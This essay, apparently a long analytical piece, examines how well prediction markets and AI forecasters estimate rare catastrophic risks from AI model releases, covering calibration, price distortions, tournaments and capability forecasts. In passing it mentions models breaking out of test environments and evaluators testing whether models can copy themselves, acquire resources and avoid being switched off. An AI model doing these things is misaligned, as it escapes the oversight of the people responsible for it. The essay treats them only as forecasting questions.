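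The models also underrated some extremes. In a second game, they gave such low probabilities to events that were about 98% likely that none did better than always answering 50%. They also set their upper estimates of quantities too low, and Lee and colleagues found the same fault in forecasts of historical American measles outbreaks. Twenty weeks ahead, the number of cases exceeded the models' 75th percentile 82% of the time, instead of the expected 25%. A model might therefore overstate the chance that a release causes an accident and understate how bad the accident would be, and the developer's rule depends on both.

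Limits on the allowed answers can also distort low forecasts. Under the logarithmic score, forecasting 0.1% when the true chance is 1% worsens the score by 0.014 on average, while forecasting 1% when the true chance is 0.1% worsens it by 0.007. A bot that cannot tell which is right loses less by erring high, so a minimum of 1% is sensible in a contest, but a developer who relied on such a bot would always delay. Rounding can have the opposite effect, because a model that answers in whole percentages must report 0.3% as either 0 or 1%. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with rare events. Fan and colleagues also imposed a minimum, raising every probability below 0.5% to 0.5% before scoring it.

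Adjusting the forecasts afterwards requires knowing which way they err. If a model's forecasts averaged 5% and should have averaged 1.5%, raising the odds to the power of about 1.4 would correct the average, close to the 1.5 in the earlier example of Platt scaling. Bringing the model that averaged 30% down to 1.5% would take a power of about 4.9, which would turn a forecast of 1% into one chance in seven billion. An adjustment fitted to one model's errors can therefore give absurd results for another model, or for the same model at a lower probability.

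*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* describes a system that estimates a distribution over the possible probabilities and reports the mean. A small chance of a much higher risk can lift that mean above the developer's threshold even when the single best guess is 0.1%, just as a suspected fault in the forecaster can. Asking any AI forecaster for such a distribution takes almost no extra effort, but the accuracy of the answer depends on how well the forecaster weights the worse possibility.

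Lee and colleagues suggest training forecasters on simulated worlds, which can supply as many rare events as needed. Nobody has yet tested whether a model that learned in simulation to tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance could do the same for a real release.

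## Why rare catastrophes defeat prices and track records

Unlike an election, a catastrophe can change what the winnings from a bet on it are worth. A contract that pays $1 after a disaster is a poor buy for anyone who expects the disaster to make the dollar useless to them. Its price can therefore be low even when the risk is high, and skilled traders have no reason to correct it.

### What a dollar is worth after a disaster

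Suppose a trader gives a disaster a probability *p* and thinks a dollar would be worth *m* times as much to them after it as it would otherwise. If they buy a contract at price *q*, they gain 1 − *q* dollars in the disaster and lose *q* dollars without it. They break even when

*p* × *m* × (1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*) × *q*, or *q*/(1 − *q*) = *m* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

The odds implied by the price are the odds of the event times the value of a dollar if it happens, relative to a dollar if it doesn't. If *p* is 5%, the odds of a disaster are 1 to 19. If dollars would be worth a tenth as much afterwards, the implied odds are 1 to 190, and the contract trades at about 0.5 cents. A developer who read that price as a probability would mistake a 5% risk for one of about 0.5%, right at its threshold. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) gives the general formula, in which the price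 of each outcome is the trader's probability weighted by what one more dollar would be worth in that outcome.

As the economist Robin Hanson points out in *Refuge Markets*, nobody would be left to collect on a bet after the end of the world. Very good outcomes distort prices too. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, gives the example of a question about whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth. People who expect such wealth have little reason to bet on it, because they would hardly need the winnings.

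A disaster that leaves people alive but poorer has the opposite effect, because they will pay extra for a contract that pays out when they need money most. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), which studies the financial risk of starting to cool the planet artificially and then having to stop, shows that markets price such an event as if it were more likely than it is. In its formula, *m* is *c*^(−γ), where *c* is the share of consumption that remains and γ measures risk aversion. If γ is 2, a disaster that halves the buyers' consumption makes a dollar worth four times as much to them, and a contract on a 0.1% risk trades at 0.4 cents. A disaster that cuts consumption by 56% raises the price above 0.5 cents, so a developer who read the price as a probability would delay needlessly.

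Inferring a probability from a price therefore requires an assumption about some investor's preferences, as *The Physical Crash Frontier* (2026) notes about stock-market options. Economists at least know how much poorer a given fall in the stock market makes shareholders, but nobody has a comparable figure for an AI catastrophe.

This matters little for the $10 billion disaster in the developer's example, which would barely change what a dollar is worth to most traders. If the company's shareholders or insurers paid extra for protection, other people could profit by selling it to them. The problem is serious for events such as the death of a tenth of humanity, where the price could be far too low or somewhat too high.

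### Money that earns nothing while it waits

Lock-up affects contracts on disasters of any size. Someone who bets against a disaster has to put up nearly a full dollar per contract and wait until the deadline to get it back. If the platform pays no interest and savings earn 4%, a dollar in five years is worth 1/1.04⁵, or 82 cents, today. Even a trader who is certain that the disaster won't happen would therefore do better with a savings account unless the contract costs at least 18 cents. The price can stay at 15 cents even if everyone who has studied the question thinks the contract is worthless.

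Locking up money until a contract settles mostly leaves low prices too high, because it deters sellers more than buyers. If a $1 contract on a 1% risk costs 0.1 cents, a buyer can expect ten times their money back. If a contract on a 0.1% risk costs 1 cent, a seller ties up 99 cents to make 0.9 cents on average. With a one-year deadline and a true risk of 0.1%, buying beats a savings account only below about 0.1 cents, and selling only above 3.9 cents. If the true risk is 1%, the limits are about 1 and 4.8 cents, so a price of 2 cents is compatible with either risk.

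Polymarket once had a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. Gebele and Matthes (2026) point out in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* that the bet against his return cost about 96 cents for months. A trader who bought at that price would earn 4.2% for locking up their money for most of a year. That is roughly what the money could have earned elsewhere, so the price doesn't show that traders thought the Second Coming had a 4% chance.

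Gebele and Matthes estimated the size of this effect across Polymarket. They took contracts that stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week and looked at the highest prices for each length of time to settlement, where the least doubt should remain. Those prices imply that traders want roughly 3% to 7% a year for locking up their money. Correcting for this removed 48% to 88% of the extra underpricing of favourites that settle later. The original underpricing may be somewhat exaggerated, because they left out contracts whose prices later reversed sharply, which excludes most upsets and makes favourites look more underpriced than they are.

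Estimates of the error that lock-up causes vary widely. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) cites Page and Clemen's study of 1,787 InTrade markets, which found errors of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points in distant contracts. Maresca had language models trade with one another on events whose true probability was known, and found that moving the deadline from four days to two years added only 0.72 points of error. Traders in real markets also lack information about distant events, while the simulation kept information constant, so the smaller figure may be closer to the effect of lock-up alone. That figure may be too low, because other studies have found that language models trade more rationally than people, but even 0.72 points is more than the developer's whole threshold.

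In Maresca's simulation, paying interest on positions removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy and raised the share of their wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%. Some platforms now pay interest. Kalshi pays 3.5% a year on cash and open positions to users in the United States who keep an average balance of at least $250. ForecastEx pays 3.13% on the market value of positions, according to Interactive Brokers' *Prediction Markets*. Polymarket offers 4% on only 13 listed events, such as the 2028 presidential election and a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine, and none of them is about AI.

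The table gives the price at which a contract with no chance of paying out can stand before betting against it becomes worthwhile.

| Time to deadline | No interest, savings earn 4% | 3.5% interest, savings earn 4% | 3.5% interest, shares earn 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.0 cents | 0.1 cents | 1.0 cents |
| 1 year | 3.8 cents | 0.5 cents | 4.2 cents |
| 5 years | 17.8 cents | 2.4 cents | 19.2 cents |

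Interest nearly solves the problem for traders who would otherwise keep their money in a savings account, but it does little for those who would otherwise buy shares, if they expect shares to earn 8% and don't mind the extra risk.

The price of a real contract on a disaster combines several of these effects. In May 2026, after an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship, traders on Polymarket put the chance of the World Health Organization declaring a hantavirus pandemic that year at 19%. By 1 June the price had fallen to 5 cents, with about $14 million traded, as Scientific American reported in *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*. An infectious-disease researcher told the magazine the chance of a global outbreak was "very, very low". With seven months left, lock-up alone could hold the price of a worthless contract at about 2 cents. Nobody can tell from the price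 how much of the other 3 cents came from real risk, longshot bias, people buying insurance, or public anxiety, the explanation the epidemiologist Bill Hanage suspected.

### How long a record it takes

An AI forecaster doesn't have to tie up money or account for what its winnings will buy, so these problems affect its forecasts only if it relies on market prices. But like a market, it has too few disasters to check its forecasts against.

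Suppose one source gives every release in some class a 1% chance of disaster and another gives 0.1%. The developer starts with no view on which is right and wants to be 20 to 1 in favour of one of them. A release that goes well shifts the odds towards 0.1%, but only by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or 1.009. A disaster shifts them towards 1% by a factor of 10. Taking logarithms turns these factors into amounts that add up from one question to the next. If 1% is right, the average shift towards it per question is

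0.01 × ln(10) − 0.99 × ln(0.999/0.99) = 0.02303 − 0.00896 = 0.01407.

Odds of 20 to 1 require a total of ln(20), or 2.996, so the developer needs 2.996/0.01407, or about 210, resolved questions. If 0.1% is right, the average shift towards it is

0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99) − 0.001 × ln(10) = 0.00904 − 0.00230 = 0.00674,

and the developer needs about 445.

Even after 210 releases, luck can make the record misleading. If the true risk is 1%, there is a 12% chance that all 210 pass without a disaster, and the record then favours the wrong source by about 7 to 1. A developer that releases ten models a year would take 21 years to reach 210 releases. The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, but successive models share training methods and safeguards, so a flaw in one is likely to be in the next.

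An AI forecaster can at least build a record on rare events faster than a market can. It could answer 445 questions about dam failures, air crashes and drug recalls in a day, and once the outcomes were known, the results would show whether it can tell 1% from 0.1% in those fields. That skill may not carry over to AI. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that the usual comparisons for human extinction by AI, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, give no information about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The argument is weaker for the developer's example, since a cyberattack that costs $10 billion resembles past events much more closely than extinction does.

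### Why "no disaster" scores so well

A forecaster who always says "no disaster" will usually look best while a track record is building up. Sempere imagines a world where a pandemic or similar catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, or once every 50 years on average. Until one happens, people who say 0% have a better record than people who correctly say 2%. Even if it happens in the fiftieth year, their average Brier scores barely differ, at 0.0196 for the 2% forecaster and 0.0200 for the 0% forecaster (lower is better). The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for a forecast of zero, but only after the catastrophe.

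Prediction markets also reward underestimating rare catastrophes. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* observes that traders who greatly overestimate the risk of an existential catastrophe gradually lose their money, while those who underestimate it lose nothing until it happens, and perhaps not even then. A trader who keeps selling contracts for 0.5 cents that are really worth 1 cent makes a small profit 99 times out of 100. After profiting on ten events in a row, this trader would pass the test of skill used on Polymarket, as buyers of favourites can.

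Developers of AI forecasters may also be rewarding this habit by tuning their systems on questions that resolve within weeks or months. Sempere points out that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for short-term questions but could be a bad one over decades. Forecasters may not know they have picked up the rule.

### Superforecasters and experts on extinction

Careful people can disagree by a factor of ten, and keep disagreeing, when there is no record to show who is right. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts gave probabilities for long-run catastrophes and spent months trying to persuade each other.

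| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| At least a tenth of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 9% | 20% |

The superforecasters' and experts' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differ about eightfold, nearly as much as the developer's 1% and 0.1%. Nobody can settle the disagreement with a track record. The superforecasters earned theirs on questions that resolved within a few years. On the tournament's AI questions that have since resolved, both groups mostly expected too little progress. Relying on the experts isn't safe either. One superforecaster wrote afterwards that nobody in the tournament seemed to have substantial expertise in machine learning. Experts who choose to study a danger may also be more worried about it than the evidence warrants.

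The institute then tried a smaller project with 22 people, some very worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, but hardly changed their minds. The researchers looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring the groups closer. They expected the best one to close only about one percentage point of the gap. Part of the disagreement was about timing. The worried group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

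### Early warnings and smaller steps

Forecasters could instead predict smaller events that happen more often. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* suggests markets in near misses, such as large meteors that pass between the Earth and the Moon, or the rate of nuclear accidents. People who are too optimistic or too pessimistic about these events would lose money often enough to learn. For AI, the equivalent might be a contract on how often models break out of their test environments.

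The developer would still have to convert the rate of near misses into the risk of a disaster. The forum user Scrooge McDuck proposes in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* that deaths from AI may follow a power law, as deaths from plagues and wars do. Suppose an accurate market puts the chance of a $100 million accident at 10%. If accidents become 3.2 times rarer with each tenfold increase in size, the chance of a $10 billion accident is about 1%. If they become ten times rarer, it is 0.1%. The developer would need to see many large accidents to tell which rate is right. The power law may also not hold at all. Scrooge McDuck notes that some people expect AI to go from a few deaths in self-driving cars to killing everyone, with nothing in between.

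Existing markets are too thin to help. Manifold has a series of contracts on how many people an AI disaster will kill before 2029. When *Probability of AI-caused disaster* examined them, most had fewer than 15 traders. The price for at least 10,000 deaths was 56%, higher than the price for at least 1,000, even though any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000.

An informative warning sign can also be unlikely to appear. One question in the institute's smaller project was whether independent evaluators would conclude by 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said a yes would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. But they gave a yes only about a 1% chance, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the question.

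Another approach is to break the disaster into steps and forecast each one. The developer might estimate a 50% chance that capable attackers try to misuse the model, a 20% chance that they then get past its safeguards, a 20% chance that this leads to real damage, and a 5% chance that the damage reaches $10 billion. Multiplying these gives 0.1%. The first steps happen often enough to check the forecasts for them. For example, if the safeguards fail either 20% or 36% of the time, about 50 independent attempts would usually be enough to favor the correct rate by 20 to 1.

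But errors multiply too. If each of the four estimates is too low by a factor of 1.8, which is an easy mistake, the true risk is about 1%. Each estimate also has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Attackers who have got past the safeguards are probably more capable than average, so the usual rate of damage would be too low for them. Almost no past cases exist for estimating the last step, and the list leaves out any route to disaster that nobody has thought of. Sempere suspects that forecasters often start without the right hypothesis about AI.

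### Betting on what a later panel will say

People can also bet on a later opinion instead of the event. Fox, in *Bets on an Extreme Future*, suggests betting on how people will bet closer to the event, when they will probably know more. A panel of investigators could estimate a year from now how risky the release was, and the developer could ask traders today to predict that estimate. That question resolves whether or not a disaster happens.

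Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, work out how to pay people in such a market. Forecasters report one after another, and after each report the market has some chance of closing. When it closes, everyone except the last few receives a score based on the final report. If that report is *r*, someone who reported *p* scores

*r* × ln(*p*) + (1 − *r*) × ln(1 − *p*),

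which is highest when *p* equals *r*. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting honestly, provided the final forecaster knows more than they do and also reports honestly.

An ordinary market that pays out according to its own last price lacks this safeguard. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls it a bubble without a fundamental value, because nothing outside the market determines what a contract is worth. In one example from the paper, the organisers of a market on whether scientific results would replicate paid traders according to the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market had predicted 75% of the replications correctly, but its traders had expected real outcomes to decide their payments, so its accuracy is not evidence that paying by final price works.

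Even with a well-designed payment, someone has to choose the panel. Traders will price AI extinction at about 0.4% if the panel consists of superforecasters like those in the tournament, and at about 3% if it consists of experts. The price would then accurately predict the panel's estimate, but that estimate would still be disputed.

### Loans and shelters

A bet on the end of the world can be structured as a loan, so that the pessimist can use the money before the predicted catastrophe. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes how the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 in 2017 to Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to destroy humanity. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* describes Caplan paying Greg Colbourn $250 in return for $500 on the same terms.

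These bets measure beliefs very crudely. Colbourn's deal amounts to borrowing at roughly 20% to 25% a year above inflation. That makes sense for someone who expects to be dead by 2030, but also for someone who wants publicity for the cause, as a commenter suggested under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. The lender might accept the same terms whether they put the risk at 10% or at one in ten million. A bettor can also be right about the collapse but wrong about its date. *You can't really bet on doom* gives the example of someone who bets on a collapse by 2030 and loses because it comes in 2032.

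Ordinary interest rates should also contain some information about the risk of catastrophe, since people who expect the world to end soon have less reason to save. But, as Fox says, most people who don't save for retirement just don't plan ahead.

Hanson's alternative is to trade tickets to a shelter that could survive a disaster. People would pay more for a ticket if they thought a catastrophe was becoming more likely. Comparing its price with that of a ticket to an ordinary resort would remove the effect of general changes in wealth or interest rates. *Compare Refuge, Resort* lists factors that would still distort the comparison, including the risk that the holder can't reach the shelter in time or that its managers refuse to honour the ticket. One reader of Hanson's proposal expected those in power to confiscate the tickets. A shelter would also give little protection against many harms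 AI might cause, such as a cyberattack on banks.

Loans could in principle reveal small risks as well as large ones. For a one-year loan of $100, ignoring ordinary interest, a lender who sees a 1% chance of the world ending should ask for $101.01 back, and one who sees a 0.1% chance should ask for $100.10, a difference of 91 cents. *Doom loans* points out that the borrower probably plans to spend the money and may be unable to repay it. For most private borrowers, that risk alone would add more than 91 cents to the repayment a lender should ask for.

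## How well AI's own progress has been forecast

Forecasts of AI disasters may take decades to score, but forecasts of what AI models will be able to do can be scored every few months. Capability forecasts are the best available check on whether skill at forecasting elections and wars carries over to AI. The developer needs that check because AI forecasters have earned their reputation almost entirely on other subjects.

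### What the tournament's participants expected

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters' and experts' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed eightfold. The tournament also asked short-run questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers by September 2025. On these, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

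On AI, both groups did badly. The table gives the probabilities they assigned in 2022 to what AI systems went on to achieve.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
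| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Across all 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The institute says this is partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Expecting little change worked well on most of the tournament's questions but poorly on those about AI.

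The experts' forecasts on AI were closer than the superforecasters', but not necessarily because the experts understood it better. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. If specialists tend to expect more progress in their own field, they will look well informed whenever that field moves fast.

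### Benchmarks and other measures

The funder Open Philanthropy commissioned an earlier tournament on the Metaculus website in 2019. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of its 111 questions that had resolved. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and of the number of AI papers. When Prieto pooled all the questions, these errors cancelled out, leaving no overall bias.

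Some of the errors in forecasting computing power had little to do with AI. Prieto blames a temporary jump in chip prices, probably caused by shortages after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. The forecasts were also less accurate than usual for Metaculus, but many of the questions closed more than a year before their answers were known, which made them harder to forecast.

The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people on how far AI would progress by the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group, compared their median forecasts with the results. The forecasts were almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% forecast, 40.7% achieved), and on a test of machine-learning research. They were too low on hacking competitions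 (62% forecast, 82% achieved) and simple computer tasks (60% forecast, 73% achieved), and too high on fixing software bugs (88% forecast, 81% achieved).

Other groups did much worse on FrontierMath, even with more recent information. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes joining a forecasting panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public in August 2025. Todd forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI systems reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

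### Prices on mathematical milestones

Mathematics offers the most direct comparison of market prices with outcomes. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* traded at about 30 cents in April 2025, and Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* was at 44% on 1 July. AI systems reached gold level later that month. Both prices were far above the superforecasters' 2.3%, but the traders had seen three more years of news.

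Polymarket had a similar contract, on which 929 people traded about $1 million. AI had reached gold level, but the last trades shown by Struct, a website that tracks Polymarket, priced Yes at 0.1 cents. The contract paid out only if one of two named competitions showed that an AI had won. Kalshi's contract also named bodies to verify the result, so its 30-cent price may partly have reflected doubt about verification. Polymarket's contract for 2026 traded at about 82 cents that June, but only $6,000 had been traded on it.

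The Millennium Prize Problems were a harder test. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven, six of which were still open in mid-2026. That summer, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI about a 5% chance of solving one before the end of the year, according to Alexander. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations describing fluid flow can break down in finite time, along with a computer-checked version. By December, AI-assisted work had solved several of the problems, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026).

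Some earlier low forecasts about these problems had been right. Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* stood at 0.8% for a solution before July 2025, and none came. People thought AI might eventually solve one, but mainly expected it to take longer. In November 2025, the forecast on a Metaculus question by isinlor (2020) was a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium Problem.

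In May 2026, Manifold's play-money market *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI* stood at 27%. It was due to close at the end of 2027. If a solution was equally likely in every month until then, 27% implied about a 12% chance for the rest of 2026. The deadline in the title is the end of 2028, which would lower the figure to about 8%. Both figures are higher than the forecasters' 5%, so the market was somewhat closer, but one outcome can't show that it was the better source.

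Traders bet real money on a different question, when the next Millennium Prize would be awarded. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* lists Kalshi contracts that pay if the Clay Institute announces an award, and in June the contract for an award before 2027 cost 3 cents. That price may well prove accurate, because nobody had received a new prize by early December. The contracts' rules also require a positive proof, not a disproof. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI's result amounts to a disproof, and the company will not claim the prize. A contract on an AI disaster could similarly fail to pay if its rules left out the kind of disaster that happened.

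### The forecasts of a treaty

FutureSearch and Preseen gave a verified treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI a 1% and 2.2% chance, respectively. Alexander, whose allies had recently put much of their money and effort into such a treaty, did not defer to these forecasts. He argued on Astral Codex Ten that the question probably lay outside what AI forecasters are good at, and that AI experts had previously predicted the future of AI better than superforecasters. He admitted that it looked bad to reject the forecasts the first time they were unwelcome.

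The experts' better record is mostly on test scores and other technical milestones. Whether two governments will sign a treaty is closer to the geopolitical questions on which AI forecasters have done well. An error about AI progress could also push the forecast either way, since faster progress might frighten the two governments into an agreement or convince each that it could win the race. Verification, which would rely on cryptographic checks of what data centres are doing, is the part of the question with the least precedent.

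### Why forecasts of AI progress have been too low

Todd's own errors came partly from relying on past rates of change. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also thought in percentage points, but steady progress tends to multiply low benchmark scores, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since.

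If this explanation is right, forecasts of an AI disaster could be too low for the same reason. Suppose the risks from four successive models were 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4%. A forecaster who used the average, about 0.19%, as the base rate for the next model would favour release. Continuing the doubling gives 0.8%, which favours delay. But nobody can observe these risks directly, and they could also fall as safeguards improve. Astra, for example, refused far more forbidden cyber requests than the earlier model did.

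Some of the experts Alexander spoke to doubt that there is a problem to explain. One argument for their view is that errors about AI are not independent. If the four outcomes in the tournament's table were unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But one unexpectedly fast trend could produce all four, and then the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the probability of the least likely outcome. The four misses would then be closer to a single unlucky miss.

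The errors recurred, which counts against explaining them as a single surprise, since forecasters should have adjusted after seeing it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes contests that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ran between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters and AI experts both underestimated benchmark scores, and some results fell far out in the upper tail of their forecasts. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

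A shared cause of errors would still matter to the developer, whatever it implies about the forecasters' skill. If AI abilities jump unexpectedly, forecasts of hacking, weapons and loss of control will all be too low at once, and a year of accurate forecasts before the jump would give the developer no warning.

Steinhardt's contests also support the view that specialists know more about AI than general forecasters do, as does an older survey. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* credits the 352 AI scientists surveyed in 2016 with foreseeing the AI boom, and a 2023 check found their milestone forecasts about right.

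Other specialists have also forecast badly. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, cited by Todd, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem in about 2054. OpenAI set its new model to work on all six remaining problems on 1 September 2026, a week before it announced the proof. Even OpenAI, which had the best information, was surprised. Its researcher Noam Brown told reporters, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

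So the developer has some reason to prefer a machine-learning specialist's forecast of what the next model will be able to do. But skill at predicting benchmark scores helps little with the rest of a disaster forecast, such as the number of attackers and the damage they do. The developer could give an AI forecaster the specialists' capability estimates and ask it to forecast the rest.

### From capability to risk

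It is tempting to conclude that people who underestimate AI progress must also underestimate the danger. The two can come apart because the probability of a disaster is

*P*(disaster) = *P*(ability) × *P*(disaster | ability) + *P*(no ability) × *P*(disaster | no ability).

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that the next model will be able to break into well-defended networks unaided, and puts the risk of disaster at 2% if it can and 0.05% if it can't. The total risk is then about 0.25%. But suppose the ability was really 50% likely, and defenders would cope better than the forecaster thought, so that the risk with the ability was only 0.2%. The correct total would be 0.125%, so the forecaster underestimated the probability of the ability fivefold and still overestimated the risk twofold. If the 2% had been right, the correct total would have been just over 1%, and a developer relying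 on the forecaster's estimate would have released the model when it should have delayed.

Benchmarks can test forecasts of AI's capabilities, but almost nothing tests forecasts of its real-world effects, and the evidence on those is mixed. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. Most forecasters expected little effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

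The survey's questions about dangerous abilities come closest to the developer's problem. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework rated its models' abilities from low to critical in several areas. Respondents gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would do the same, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose. Epoch AI attributes the low 30% forecast mostly to doubts that models could give non-experts meaningful help with biology, and notes that superforecasters and biology experts made the same mistake in another study. The ratings measure what a model could help someone do, so they can rise without anyone being harmed.

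The people who forecast best do not agree about the danger either. Among the tournament's participants, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with any of the long-term risk estimates the institute examined.

A bias about capability also tends to matter more before a training run than after it. Before the run, nobody knows what the model will be able to do, and a forecast that underestimates its abilities can make the run look safer than it is. After training, the developer can test the model. If the tests are good, the first term in the formula is largely known, and the developer mostly needs the probability of disaster given the abilities it has found.

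## What a subsidy buys

In sport and politics markets, informed traders win money from gamblers. To get that probability from a market, the developer would have to put up the money instead. Dan Schwarz, in Asterisk (2026), estimates that sport makes up about 90% of Kalshi's trading volume. He found only dozens of markets on AI, with $25 million traded in total, on questions such as which company will have the top model on a given date.

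### Why informed traders don't bet with each other

*Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) proves that perfectly rational traders would not trade with each other. It illustrates the reasoning with a small example in which two traders consider an even bet of $1 on whether an event will happen. An investigation could have produced any of five findings, with these chances.

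| Finding | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

Ann wins if the event happens, and Bob wins if it doesn't. Ann learns only whether the finding is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}, and Bob learns only whether it is in {1}, {2, 3} or {4, 5}. The finding is 3, so Ann knows it is 3 or 4, which makes the event two-thirds likely. Bob knows it is 2 or 3, which makes the event one-third likely. Each thinks they have a two-thirds chance of winning, so both seem to have reason to bet.

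Now suppose Ann and Bob each consider what the other's willingness to bet reveals. If the finding were 1, Bob would know it and refuse, because the event would be 80% likely. So if Ann knows only that the finding is 1 or 2, and Bob accepts, it must be 2. The event then has a 25% chance, and Ann should refuse. In the same way, Bob should refuse when he knows only that the finding is 4 or 5. When Ann knows only that the finding is 3 or 4, she can work out that Bob would refuse if it were 4, so the bet can go ahead only if it is 3, when the chance is exactly 50%. Neither then expects to gain, so a small fee or a slight dislike of risk is enough to stop the trade.

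The proof assumes that traders don't need insurance and agree about what each piece of evidence means. People who disagree about AI risk interpret the evidence differently. The worried and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's project knew each other's arguments, and their risk estimates still differed by a factor of 250, so they might well bet with each other. But a bet between people whose opinions are fixed doesn't pay anyone to find out more.

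A second result, from Grossman and Stiglitz's *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, concerns a market where some traders pay for research and the rest learn what they can from the price. If the price revealed everything the researchers knew, the others would get it for nothing, and nobody would pay for research. But if nobody did research, the first person to do so would profit. The market can settle only if something, such as unpredictable buying and selling, partly hides what the researchers know and lets them earn back their costs.

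In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, more of this noise leaves the price equally informative, because it attracts just enough extra researchers to offset it. Cheaper research makes the price more informative. They also expect little trading when nearly everybody is informed or when nobody is. Both points are relevant to a market whose traders can all buy the same AI forecast for a few dollars.

### Hanson's market maker

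A sponsor can pay for research without relying on gamblers' losses by agreeing to lose money to people who improve the price. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson 2003) proposes doing this with an automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price and takes the other side of any trade. It adapts a scoring rule, which pays a forecaster according to the accuracy of a report. Anyone can replace the current report if they agree to pay the previous forecaster's score and collect their own. Each person then gains or loses only by how much they improved or worsened the forecast. The sponsor collects the score of the opening report and pays the score of the last, so the cost doesn't depend on how many people took part in between.

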